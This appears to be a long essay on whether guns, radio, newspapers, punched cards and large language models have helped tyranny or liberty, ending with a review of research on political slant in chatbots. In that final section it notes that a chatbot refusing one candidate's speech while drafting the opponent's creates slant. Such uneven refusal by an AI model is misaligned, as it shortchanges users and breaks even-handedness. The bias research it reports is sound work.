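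The result for gunpowder held when Whatley compared it with the same analysis of 17 harmless goods. Spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry, which was unrelated to African wars, also predicted more slave exports when Whatley used it as an instrumental variable. A rise in slave exports, in turn, drew in more gunpowder for two or three years. Whatley concludes that guns and slave-taking reinforced each other in a cycle.

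The evidence that gunpowder shipments increased slave exports is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. Whatley writes that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over five years. If that held generally, a 10% increase in gunpowder would have multiplied slave exports more than fiftyfold, but shipments often changed by more than 10% without slave exports changing on anything like that scale.

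The musket was as cheap and simple in West Africa as anywhere else, but Orwell's rule failed there because of who could get one. African rulers and merchants bought most of their guns and much of their powder from European ships, whose traders wanted slaves. A community without guns was an easy target for its neighbours, and the surest way to get guns was to sell captives. Even people who had no wish to raid others therefore had a reason to do so.

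The weak can also use their new weapons on people weaker still. City Journal's *When Do Weapons Make Things Worse?* (2026) describes a working paper that distinguishes how deadly a weapon is from how easily its owner can attack without being hit back. Deadly weapons can keep the peace if victims can retaliate, but otherwise they encourage raiding. One example is the Comanche, who had no state and traded for guns. They raided scattered Mexican settlements on horseback from so far away that the Mexicans could rarely hit back, and the Comanche population tripled over a century. As City Journal points out, the paper relies on a theoretical model and a few historical cases, so it proves little. But it does make Orwell's proviso more precise, since the missing "answer" in these cases was retaliation.

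### Did Japan give up the gun?

The same working paper uses Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, as an example of a peaceful society with plenty of guns. Many English-speaking readers have learned instead that Japan gave up its guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told how the Japanese acquired firearms from the Portuguese in 1543, improved them, and then went back to the sword. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had beaten swords by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from them for more than two centuries. For Perrin, this showed that a society can decide to abandon a technology.

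Japanese historians have rejected this account. According to Enomoto, they found that both peasants and warriors went on owning guns and that Perrin's book did not match the archives, yet writers on gun control still treat it as established fact. According to Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), villagers for most of the period regarded guns as farm tools for scaring or killing animals that damaged the crops, and did not use them in quarrels with other people. From the 1840s, fear of masterless samurai and other vagrants led villagers to see guns as weapons.

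Guns became less important in Japan mainly because there was hardly any warfare. The historian Conrad Totman wrote in a review that "guns went out of style because war ended" (quoted in lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, 2021). A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) already doubted that a closed feudal country at peace could prove Perrin's point. Showing that people can renounce a weapon would require a case in which they gave it up while it was still useful to them.

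Japan under the shoguns is an awkward case for Orwell. Many villages had guns, yet the shoguns ruled for more than 250 years, through thousands of peasant protests. Perrin's mistaken picture of a warrior class ruling a disarmed population would have fitted Orwell's argument better. The shoguns kept power partly because samurai had guns too, and the authorities registered and licensed the villagers' guns. The villagers' own habits also mattered, because people who thought of their guns as tools for keeping boars out of the rice did little to frighten the government.

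### Who could own a gun in Nazi Germany?

American opponents of gun control often claim that Hitler disarmed the Germans before he enslaved them. The lawyer Stephen Halbrook has made the most detailed case for a version of this claim. The democratic Weimar Republic passed a law in 1928 that required permits to buy or carry firearms, and some local authorities kept registers of owners. Halbrook argues that after 1933 the Nazis used these records, along with house searches, to disarm Communists, Social Democrats and Jews, and so made resistance harder.

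The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt replies that the Nazis loosened the rules for most Germans. The Weapons Act of March 1938 dropped the permit requirement for buying rifles and shotguns but kept it for handguns. It lowered the minimum age from 20 to 18, made permits valid for three years instead of one, and exempted Nazi Party officials, among others, from much of the law. The same act barred Jews from making or dealing in guns. In November 1938, immediately after the pogrom known as Kristallnacht, the government forbade them to own any weapons, including clubs and knives.

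Halbrook and Harcourt agree on most of these facts but disagree about whether to call the result gun control and what it implies for gun laws in a democracy. Halbrook's evidence shows that a government can misuse a register its predecessor created for other reasons. Hitler disarmed the people he meant to persecute but made it easier for his supporters and most other Germans to buy rifles, so the larger claim that he disarmed the German people is false.

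The number of guns therefore mattered less than which side their owners were on. Jews made up less than 1% of the German population in 1933, so if every adult had owned a rifle, Jews would have held fewer than one in a hundred of them. Many of the rest would have belonged to people who supported or tolerated the persecution. Orwell wrote of "the common people" as if they were all on one side. When they are divided, arming everyone equally does little for a small minority.

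Cheap weapons also helped the Nazis before they took power. By January 1933 the SA, the party's private army, had more than 400,000 members, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. Most SA men fought in the streets with fists, clubs and knives, and some had pistols. Once Hitler was chancellor, his colleague Hermann Göring made tens of thousands of SA and SS men and other nationalists auxiliary police in Prussia, the largest German state, and gave them guns. They used their new powers against the Communists and Social Democrats they had been fighting a month earlier.

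The Warsaw ghetto uprising gives some support to Halbrook's view that arms could have helped the victims. In April 1943, several hundred Jewish fighters, armed mainly with pistols, home-made bombs and a few rifles, forced German troops to retreat on the first day. They held out for nearly a month. The Germans used artillery and flamethrowers, and burned the ghetto down building by building.

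## What happened when dictators and their movements took up radio, newspapers and punched cards?

Fascists admired modern machinery well beyond weapons. In 1909 the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, whose Futurist movement later supplied some of the first Fascists, declared a racing car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, a famous Greek statue. *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), by the American historian Jeffrey Herf, describes a German version of this enthusiasm. Many German nationalists had seen machines, like parliaments and banks, as products of a soulless foreign civilisation. Herf traced how writers such as Ernst Jünger, and contributors to engineering journals, came to describe machines as expressions of will and of German culture, which let nationalists love aeroplanes while still despising parliament. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, called the mixture "steely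 romanticism".

People can admire machines without supporting liberal democracy, so the paradox that Herf's title suggests is not a real one. Enthusiasm for machines was also not limited to the right. Lenin said in 1920 that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and Franklin Roosevelt's government built dams to bring electricity to the Tennessee Valley. Admiration for machines is therefore weak evidence about whom they helped.

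### Radio against the Nazis, then for them

Goebbels said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested claims like this against election results. This was possible because the content of German broadcasts changed abruptly twice.

Until 1929 a regulation kept party politics off German radio. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against paying First World War reparations, and the government responded with political broadcasts. Over the next three years the stations gave airtime to ministers and mainstream parties, almost none to the Nazis and none to the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared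 with four times in the previous ten years. Hitler, who had never been on the air before, gave 16 of the 28 speeches.

| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | Pro-government, no Nazi speakers | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Pro-government, three Nazi talks | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Pro-government, no Nazi speakers | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi, no opposition speakers | 43.9% |

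The Nazi vote grew most while the party was off the air, but the Depression is a much more likely reason for this than the hostile broadcasts. To separate the two, Adena and colleagues compared places that could hear the broadcasts with places that could not. They calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts from the position and power of each transmitter and the terrain in between, and used it to predict how many households subscribed to radio.

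Transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently regardless of radio, so the researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupations, unemployment and how each district had voted in 1924, before most people had radio. In the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, districts with good reception voted no differently from the rest after these adjustments, as one would expect if radio's effect depended on what was broadcast.

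"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" finds that in September 1930, each extra percentage point of households with a radio subscription reduced the growth in the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. At the average district's predicted subscription rate of 18.76%, the reduction was about 4.1 points. On this estimate, the Nazis would have won 22.3% without radio instead of 18.2%, not far behind the Social Democrats' 24.5%. In March 1933 the effect reversed. Each point of subscriptions added 0.128 points to the Nazi gain, or 2.9 points at the average rate of 22.83%. On this estimate, the Nazis would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9% if radio had stopped broadcasting in January.

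The March figure probably overstates the effect of Nazi propaganda because it measures the switch from hostile to friendly broadcasts. Ending the hostile broadcasts would have helped the Nazis even if radio had fallen silent, unless those broadcasts had changed people's minds for good. The March election was also only half free. The police had arrested Communist leaders, and SA men attacked Social Democratic meetings. If this violence was worse in places with good reception, the figure includes some of its effects, although the adjustments for population and city status should remove part of that error.

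However, the Nazi campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that the 1930 broadcasts persuaded 36.8% of the listeners they could have persuaded, and the 1933 broadcasts only 9.8%. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. They also point out that it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because those who are put off can stay at home.

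Goebbels was therefore mostly wrong about how the Nazis took power, since they had become the largest party in parliament while radio was against them. He had a better case about what came next. Hitler's Nationalist partners won 8% in March, which gave the coalition 51.9% of the vote. Without the 2.9 points it would have had about 49%, unless some of those voters had chosen the Nationalists instead. Falling short of a majority of the vote might not have mattered much, since the government kept the elected Communists out of parliament, and that alone would have given the coalition a majority of the remaining seats.

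### Listeners who already agreed

Radio did more for the Nazis once they had a monopoly on it. In 1932 the number of new party members in a district had no clear connection with radio reception. Between February and May 1933 districts with better reception gained more members, and Adena and colleagues estimate that radio persuaded 58% of those who joined. This seems very high compared with radio's modest effect on votes. Many Germans joined in those months to protect their jobs, and the broadcasts may only have shown them who had won.

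Goebbels then had manufacturers mass-produce a cheap receiver, and the share of households with a set rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938. Because elections in these years were a sham, the researchers measured the effect of propaganda by signs of hostility to Jews. One was the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, which depended heavily on neighbours denouncing them to the police. Another was the number of antisemitic letters from residents to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. A city with a signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

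Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because party officials organised the attacks and didn't need to persuade ordinary listeners to take part.

Radio's effects varied widely between cities. During the Black Death of 1348–50, mobs murdered Jews, whom they blamed for the plague, in many German towns but not in others where Jews lived. Adena and colleagues used these massacres as a measure of deep-rooted local antisemitism. In cities with a medieval massacre, radio had between 2.6 and 3.8 times its average effect on deportations and letters. In cities without one, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought. Broadcasts that merely showed that attacks on Jews would go unpunished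 might have had no effect in these cities, but they would hardly have reduced hostility.

A massacre six centuries earlier is a rather indirect measure of what people believed in 1937. The researchers also used the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party and the inequality of landholding in 1895, which they took as a sign of discontent. By these measures, propaganda generally had no effect in the quarter of places least susceptible to it. So the evidence that propaganda failed where people disagreed with it is fairly strong, but the evidence that it backfired depends mostly on the medieval massacres.

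### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is the best-known case of radio inciting mass murder. In July 1993 Hutu extremists founded a station, RTLM, which mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on the Tutsi minority. The president, a Hutu, died on 6 April 1994 when somebody shot down his plane. Extremists then seized the government, and over about three months militias, soldiers and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. RTLM told listeners to kill and sometimes named people to look for.

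*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the hills that blocked the signal from RTLM's two transmitters as a natural experiment. The study compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. It measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 in total. Participation was 12–13% higher where the signal covered about 23 percentage points more of a village.

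Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. They include 22,000 members of militias and similar groups, of whom only 6,000 were due to the station's direct effect on villages that could hear it. The other 16,000 came from nearby villages, presumably because militias recruited their neighbours. Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, carried much less extreme material, and villages that could hear it had no more violence than others. Radio reception alone was therefore not enough, and the content made the difference.

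The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued in 2007 that commentators exaggerated radio's role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a shorter version of that work, he points out that the genocide took place almost everywhere in Rwanda, but RTLM's signal probably did not reach the whole country. Most of the killing was over by early May, before the most inflammatory of the surviving broadcasts. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no, and none named it as their most important reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person.

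The survey has an obvious weakness, because a militia recruit may not have known that his leader was acting on a broadcast. But Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than it first appears. Straus denies that radio was the main cause, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that other causes account for 90% of participation. Straus concludes that radio had "marginal and conditional effects", such as encouraging hardliners and showing local leaders who was in charge. This is close to the pattern of militias spreading violence to villages out of broadcast range.

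Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticises the estimate, arguing that reception is a poor guide to listening because people in this part of Africa often carried radios to the fields or gathered where the signal was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell his neighbours what he had heard. Errors like this would normally make radio look less influential than it was, because they blur the difference between villages with and without a signal. Danning's more damaging finding is that adding radio reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model did not help it predict participation in villages outside the data used to fit it. A real effect of 10% could easily be too small to improve predictions when villages differ so much, but the exact figure of 51,000 deserves little trust.

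### Control, rivals and belief

Between January and March 1933, a new government took control of Germany's radio transmitters, which worked as before. Chancellor Franz von Papen's government had made the takeover easier in the second half of 1932 by putting the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry and ordering a daily hour for ministers' speeches. Hitler therefore got a national system in one step, much as the Nazi police inherited the republic's gun records. Closing several thousand newspapers or bringing them under control took much longer. So broadcasting seems to have a political tendency of its own, because whoever controls the state can easily seize the few transmitters that serve millions of listeners.

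The effect of giving rivals access is less clear. The broadcasts that slowed the Nazis in 1930 were one-sided too, since the government kept its extremist opponents off the air. Adena and colleagues conclude that such restrictions can protect a young democracy. But the restrictions are also dangerous, because the Nazis used the same power to shut out everyone else after January 1933. The United States instead had many competing private stations. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit who later became openly antisemitic, reached millions of listeners every week, but his candidate for president in 1936 won only about 2% of the vote. The United States differed from Germany in too many other ways for this to prove that competition limited his political influence.

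Rival broadcasts may not be enough to counter propaganda. In Rwanda, the Tutsi-led rebels had their own station and some listeners could also receive the BBC, but Hutus who refused to take part in the genocide risked being killed as traitors. Listeners could act on a threat in a broadcast without believing the rest of it. Those who did believe RTLM were often already afraid, because the country had been at war with the rebels since 1990, and RTLM described Tutsi civilians as the rebels' accomplices. German radio had different effects in different cities, which suggests that the same broadcasts would have had much less influence on an audience without that fear.

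### A newspaper that builds a party

A newspaper can hold together an opposition movement that has no transmitter. In *Where to Begin?*, Lenin (1901) argued that Russia's scattered Marxist groups should start by founding a newspaper for the whole country. He wanted it to spread ideas, but he also called it a "collective organiser" and compared it to the scaffolding around a building, which lets the builders see and share out the work. The agents who wrote reports from each town and distributed the copies would have to stay in contact, keep secrets and work to a schedule. The party would then already have a trained network when a strike or an uprising came.

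The article appeared in *Iskra* ("The Spark"), the paper Lenin had helped to found the year before. Because the tsar's police made it impossible to publish in Russia, the editors printed it in Leipzig, then Munich, London and Geneva, and supporters smuggled it over the border. By the party's 1903 congress, most local organisations had accepted *Iskra* as their leading paper. This comes from the Soviet editors of Lenin's works, who had reason to flatter him, but the congress did officially adopt the paper.

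Lenin's plan worked partly because newspapers had to be passed from hand to hand, which gave a party with many readers many couriers who knew one another. Radio reaches listeners without couriers, so in the later 1930s the Nazis had to create local contact separately, through party "wireless wardens" who organised group listening and reported people who tuned in to foreign stations.

Newspapers helped peaceful parties in the same way. By 1914 the German Social Democrats, who competed in elections and later defended the Weimar Republic, ran about 90 daily papers. The method suits any party that needs disciplined members, whatever it plans to do with power.

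Lenin had learned from his own newspaper how useful a press could be to an opposition, and his attitude to other people's newspapers changed after the revolution. Two days after the Bolsheviks seized power, the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the Press* (1917) allowed the new government to close any publication that called for open resistance, slandered the government by distorting facts or encouraged crime. Sovnarkom's *Suppression of Hostile Newspapers* (1917) justified this by calling the bourgeois press a weapon "no less dangerous than bombs and machine guns".

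The Bolsheviks presented the decree as temporary. According to *Decree on Press was adopted*, a page of Russia's Presidential Library, they promised the press complete freedom later, limited only by the courts. Some socialists objected at once. In *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship*, a speaker recalls that these socialists had protested alongside the Bolsheviks when earlier governments closed Bolshevik papers. The Soviet's executive committee nevertheless supported the government by 34 votes to 24. By the end of 1918 the Bolsheviks had closed nearly all opposition papers, and censorship continued until 1990. Party members still read and distributed their newspaper, but doing so now tied them to a government that nobody could vote out.

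### Counting people with punched cards

Punched cards are a useful comparison with radio and newspapers because they don't persuade anyone. The American engineer Herman Hollerith developed the first successful punched-card tabulating system for the US census of 1890. A clerk punched one card for each person, with holes in positions that stood for age, sex, occupation and other details. A machine then pressed pins against the card, and wherever there was a hole, a pin went through and closed an electric circuit that advanced a counter. Later machines could also sort the cards, so an official who wanted all the farmers over 60 no longer had to read every form.

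In 1933 the German statistical office hired Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, to process the Prussian part of the national census. The census counted about half a million people of Jewish religion. The next one, in May 1939, included a supplementary card asking whether any of a person's grandparents was Jewish by race. In *Locating the Victim* (1994), the historians David Luebke and Sybil Milton described how the Nazi state combined these censuses with other records, including work books, compulsory registration of residents and a card file of the population.

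The racial question and the machine differ under Miller's Values-Principle, a test of whether a design has any other reasonable justification. It is very hard to think of another reasonable justification for recording a person's Jewish grandparents in 1939, four years after the Nuremberg laws had taken citizenship from Jews. The tabulating machine had many other justifications, since it was also used to count freight wagons and factory wages.

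Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) made a much stronger accusation: that IBM, under its president Thomas Watson, knowingly supplied the Nazis with machines and specially designed cards, and that these made the persecution faster and more thorough. Black accepted that the Nazis would have murdered Jews without them. Historians including Michael Allen and Henry Turner thought he claimed far more than his evidence supported. The police often drew up deportation lists from residents' registers and card files they forced Jewish organisations to keep. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews without needing a census.

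Black's best comparison is between the Netherlands, where the Germans and their collaborators killed about three-quarters of the Jews, and France, where they killed about a quarter. Dutch officials had built unusually complete population registers for ordinary purposes before the war, and Jacob Lentz, a civil servant, used punched cards to help the occupiers record Jews. French records were less complete, and René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service, was secretly working for the resistance. But the German administration was also much stronger in the Netherlands, and Jews in France could escape to the mountains or into neutral countries. The comparison therefore can't show how many deaths were due to the records, let alone to the machines that sorted them. Dutch resistance fighters thought the records mattered enough to set fire to Amsterdam's population registry in March 1943.

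In the same years the American government used IBM's machines to run its new pension system. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, it had to keep a lifelong account of earnings for about 26 million workers and match each employer's reports to the right person. For this work IBM developed the collator, which merged and compared two sets of cards. Monthly pensions began in 1940. Keeping these records by hand would have been very expensive, so the machines helped a welfare state at least as clearly as they helped persecution.

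The United States also used its census against a minority. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau used the 1940 returns to tell the army how many people of Japanese descent lived in each area, down to single city blocks. The army then forced about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, into camps. Census answers had been confidential by law, but Congress suspended this protection in March 1942. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, who reconstructed these events, later found that in 1943 the Bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese descent in the Washington area.

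So a democracy with courts and a free press misused the same kind of data within two years of collecting it. Public opinion did little to prevent this. In a March 1942 poll, 59% of Americans supported moving even those Japanese Americans who were citizens. But the American government did not set out to murder the people it interned, and in December 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep detaining citizens whose loyalty it accepted.

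Machines also matter less when a state has already written the dangerous information on a document that everyone carries. The Belgian colonial administration began recording ethnicity on Rwandans' identity cards in the 1930s, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks checked the cards by hand.

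## Do large language models carry political views?

A printing press spreads the words its owner supplies and a tabulating machine only sorts and counts, but a large language model composes text itself. When somebody asks a chatbot about tariffs, the reply is usually a new text that nobody at the company has read. Slant in print and radio came from authors and editors, but slant in a chatbot's reply can come from the model.

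A large language model can be said to have political views, in a weaker sense than a person does, if its answers regularly favour some positions over others. Researchers can measure this without deciding whether the model believes anything.

The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *Science* in 2025, with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, rather than minds in the making. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses what millions of people have written into something a user can question. On this account, a chatbot's remark about trade unions is a blend of other people's sentences, which the company's staff and contractors have altered. Someone who reads a pamphlet can often find out who printed it, but a chatbot's user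 can't tell which writers or employees shaped a given sentence.

### Where slant gets in

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and political slant can enter at each one. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Suppose writers there follow the phrase "tax cuts" with "for the rich" 60 times and with "for working families" 40 times. A model that predicts well will give the two continuations probabilities of about 60% and 40%. Developers therefore set the starting mixture of views when they choose sources and decide what to filter out as junk. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that the usual sources overrepresent urban, college-educated Western writers.

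A pretrained model, or base model, only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on example answers and then on human ratings, in which raters compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring answers, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

Training a model on raters' preferences can turn a modest preference among them into an answer the model gives almost every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that stresses the benefits of a minimum wage and 40% prefer one that stresses its costs, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. The developer sets how far training may move the model from its starting behaviour. In theory, one common setting raises the odds to the tenth power, to about 58 to 1. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the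 first about 98% of the time.

Developers also write rules and reward answers that follow them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several desired traits, including answering so that nobody could tell whether the chatbot was conservative or liberal. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, can reinforce such rules, and a company can rewrite it without retraining the model.

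Refusals can create a slant too. A model that drafts a speech for one candidate and declines to draft one for the opponent favours the first, even if every sentence in the speech is true. Many chatbots also now search the web before answering. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan.

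The later stages of training seem to affect a model's political leanings more than pretraining does. In an experiment reported in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 18 models each chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. Sixteen consistently chose Biden, but base models, which have only been pretrained, leaned towards him less than their adjusted versions did. Researchers who compared base and adjusted models from seven companies found that for six of the companies, the later training shifted the model towards its developer's own country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant leaning for or against China as a base model and strongly favoured it afterwards.

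Neuman and colleagues also compared the base and adjusted versions of a small Llama model made by Meta, using 12 questionnaires. The adjusted version was further left by 11% of the scale on average, mostly because of a questionnaire on sexist attitudes. The base model strongly agreed with every statement in it, such as the claim that women seek power by controlling men, and the adjusted model disagreed with them all. Without that questionnaire the average difference is about 3%, and without the authoritarianism questionnaire as well it disappears. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so it may simply have tended to agree.

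*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger argument that a left lean follows from the goals of this later training, because developers reward models for avoiding harm and being fair. But conservatives also appeal to harm and fairness, as when they oppose abortion as a harm to the unborn or call racial preferences in hiring unfair. The direction of the training's political effect depends on whose examples of harm and fairness the raters and rule-writers have in mind.

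### Three ways of measuring slant

The simplest test is to give a model the questionnaires that political scientists give to people. Neuman and colleagues gave seven leading models a dozen of these, including one from the Pew Research Center that asks people to choose between opposing statements on issues such as immigration and regulation. On average, the models scored 13% further left than a typical American. ChatGPT was 34% further left, DeepSeek was 15% further left, and Google's Gemini showed no measurable lean. The researchers used the models' own estimates of the typical American's score, which is a weak baseline, but they report that using the midpoint of each questionnaire's scale would barely change the results.

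For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" rather than asking for opinions. Each model then read its own descriptions in new conversations and rated how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive.

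The largest differences were between languages and regions. Models from American companies, writing in English, described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language also had its own effect, since the same model's assessments changed with the language the researchers used. *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), reports a similar pattern, in which models generally favoured democratic leaders but treated authoritarian ones more favourably when the researchers wrote in Mandarin.

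Buyl and colleagues' title goes a little beyond their evidence. They did not try to identify causes, and a Chinese company's model may reflect the censored text it learned from as much as its makers' intentions. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used statements from a German voting-advice website, found that larger models leaned further left but that a model's country of origin had no significant effect. The two results are compatible because a Chinese developer has little reason to care about German domestic policy but strong reasons to care about how its model describes Hong Kong's opposition.

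*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI came second, although it advertises its model Grok as unbiased. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and of higher quality.

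Hall acknowledges that people can perceive a correct answer as biased or a false one as balanced. This problem is smaller here than it would be for questions on a topic like climate science, because most of the 30 questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, depend on values.

### Answers that change with the wording

Röttger and colleagues challenged the questionnaire method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Earlier researchers had usually forced models to choose one of the options. Models gave different answers when they were free not to choose, when the forcing instruction changed, when the statement was paraphrased, and when they were asked to write freely about the topic. A score from one wording may therefore depend on the wording as much as on the model.

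Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, borrowed a technique from school testing that allows for how hard each item is. For example, nearly everyone agrees that governments should help disaster victims, so agreeing shows little about a person's politics, whereas agreeing that the state should own the banks shows a lot. They also counted refusals separately, and concluded that unmodified models often avoided political questions rather than taking sides. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left-right score hides too much. They found closed models markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones.

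The developers' own tests also use open questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors, and that charged liberal prompts produced more bias in its models than charged conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias. That figure is low partly because most of those responses concern nonpolitical matters such as recipes, code and homework. The test did not cover web search.

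Anthropic tests its chatbot, Claude, and competing models with pairs of requests, such as an essay defending Democratic health policy and an essay defending the Republican alternative. A grading model checks whether both replies are equally helpful and thorough. In a November 2025 test with 1,350 pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66%. Conditions differed, since Claude had its system prompt and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

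Here is how three companies' models fared on the different tests:

| Test | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues, descriptions of political figures | Most favourable to progressive figures among American models | Close to xAI | At the opposite end from Google |
| Neuman and colleagues, questionnaires | No measurable lean | Furthest left, with Perplexity | Not tested |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, public ratings | Close to neutral | Furthest left | Second furthest left |
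| Anthropic, paired requests | 97% even-handed | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |

The results disagree partly because the model versions differ and partly because the tests measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties, as Anthropic's test requires, and still lean to one side when pressed for a verdict. Gemini can therefore fairly be called progressive on one test and neutral on another. Still, the evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 generally lean left is fairly strong, because questionnaires, simulated votes and the public's ratings mostly agree.

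Automated graders may also be biased. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified far-left material 19.2% of the time but far-right material only 2.0% of the time. Anthropic found that its grader and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, more often than human graders agreed with one another. This agreement shows consistency, but two models trained on similar text could share a bias.

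### What governments and owners do

Most of the slant measured so far is probably unintended. Neuman and colleagues think it emerged from the text the models learned from and the way they were trained, and they reject the idea that programmers conspired to create it. But governments and owners have tried to shape what models produce.

China regulates what chatbots can say. Since August 2023, generative AI services open to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and the rules forbid pornography, discrimination, ethnic hatred and content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard for checking compliance, published in February 2024, each developer should keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The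 second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by building a chatbot that avoids politics.

President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only models that federal agencies buy. It requires truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can meet the requirement partly by disclosing its system prompt or test results. In October it was still unclear how to comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In December the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documentation about the models they buy, give users a way to report biased answers, and write the requirements into contracts.

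The order's general principle would also forbid a right-wing slant, but the only ideology it singles out, diversity, equity and inclusion, belongs to the left. Because the order bars intentional bias, it may also miss bias that training produces unintentionally. Andrew Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems) objected that the order gave no guidance on how to define or measure bias, which left the decision to technology executives. The order's influence may still extend beyond government contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its political neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

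A firm that ignores the American order may lose federal customers, while one that ignores the Chinese rules can't legally offer its chatbot to the public in China.

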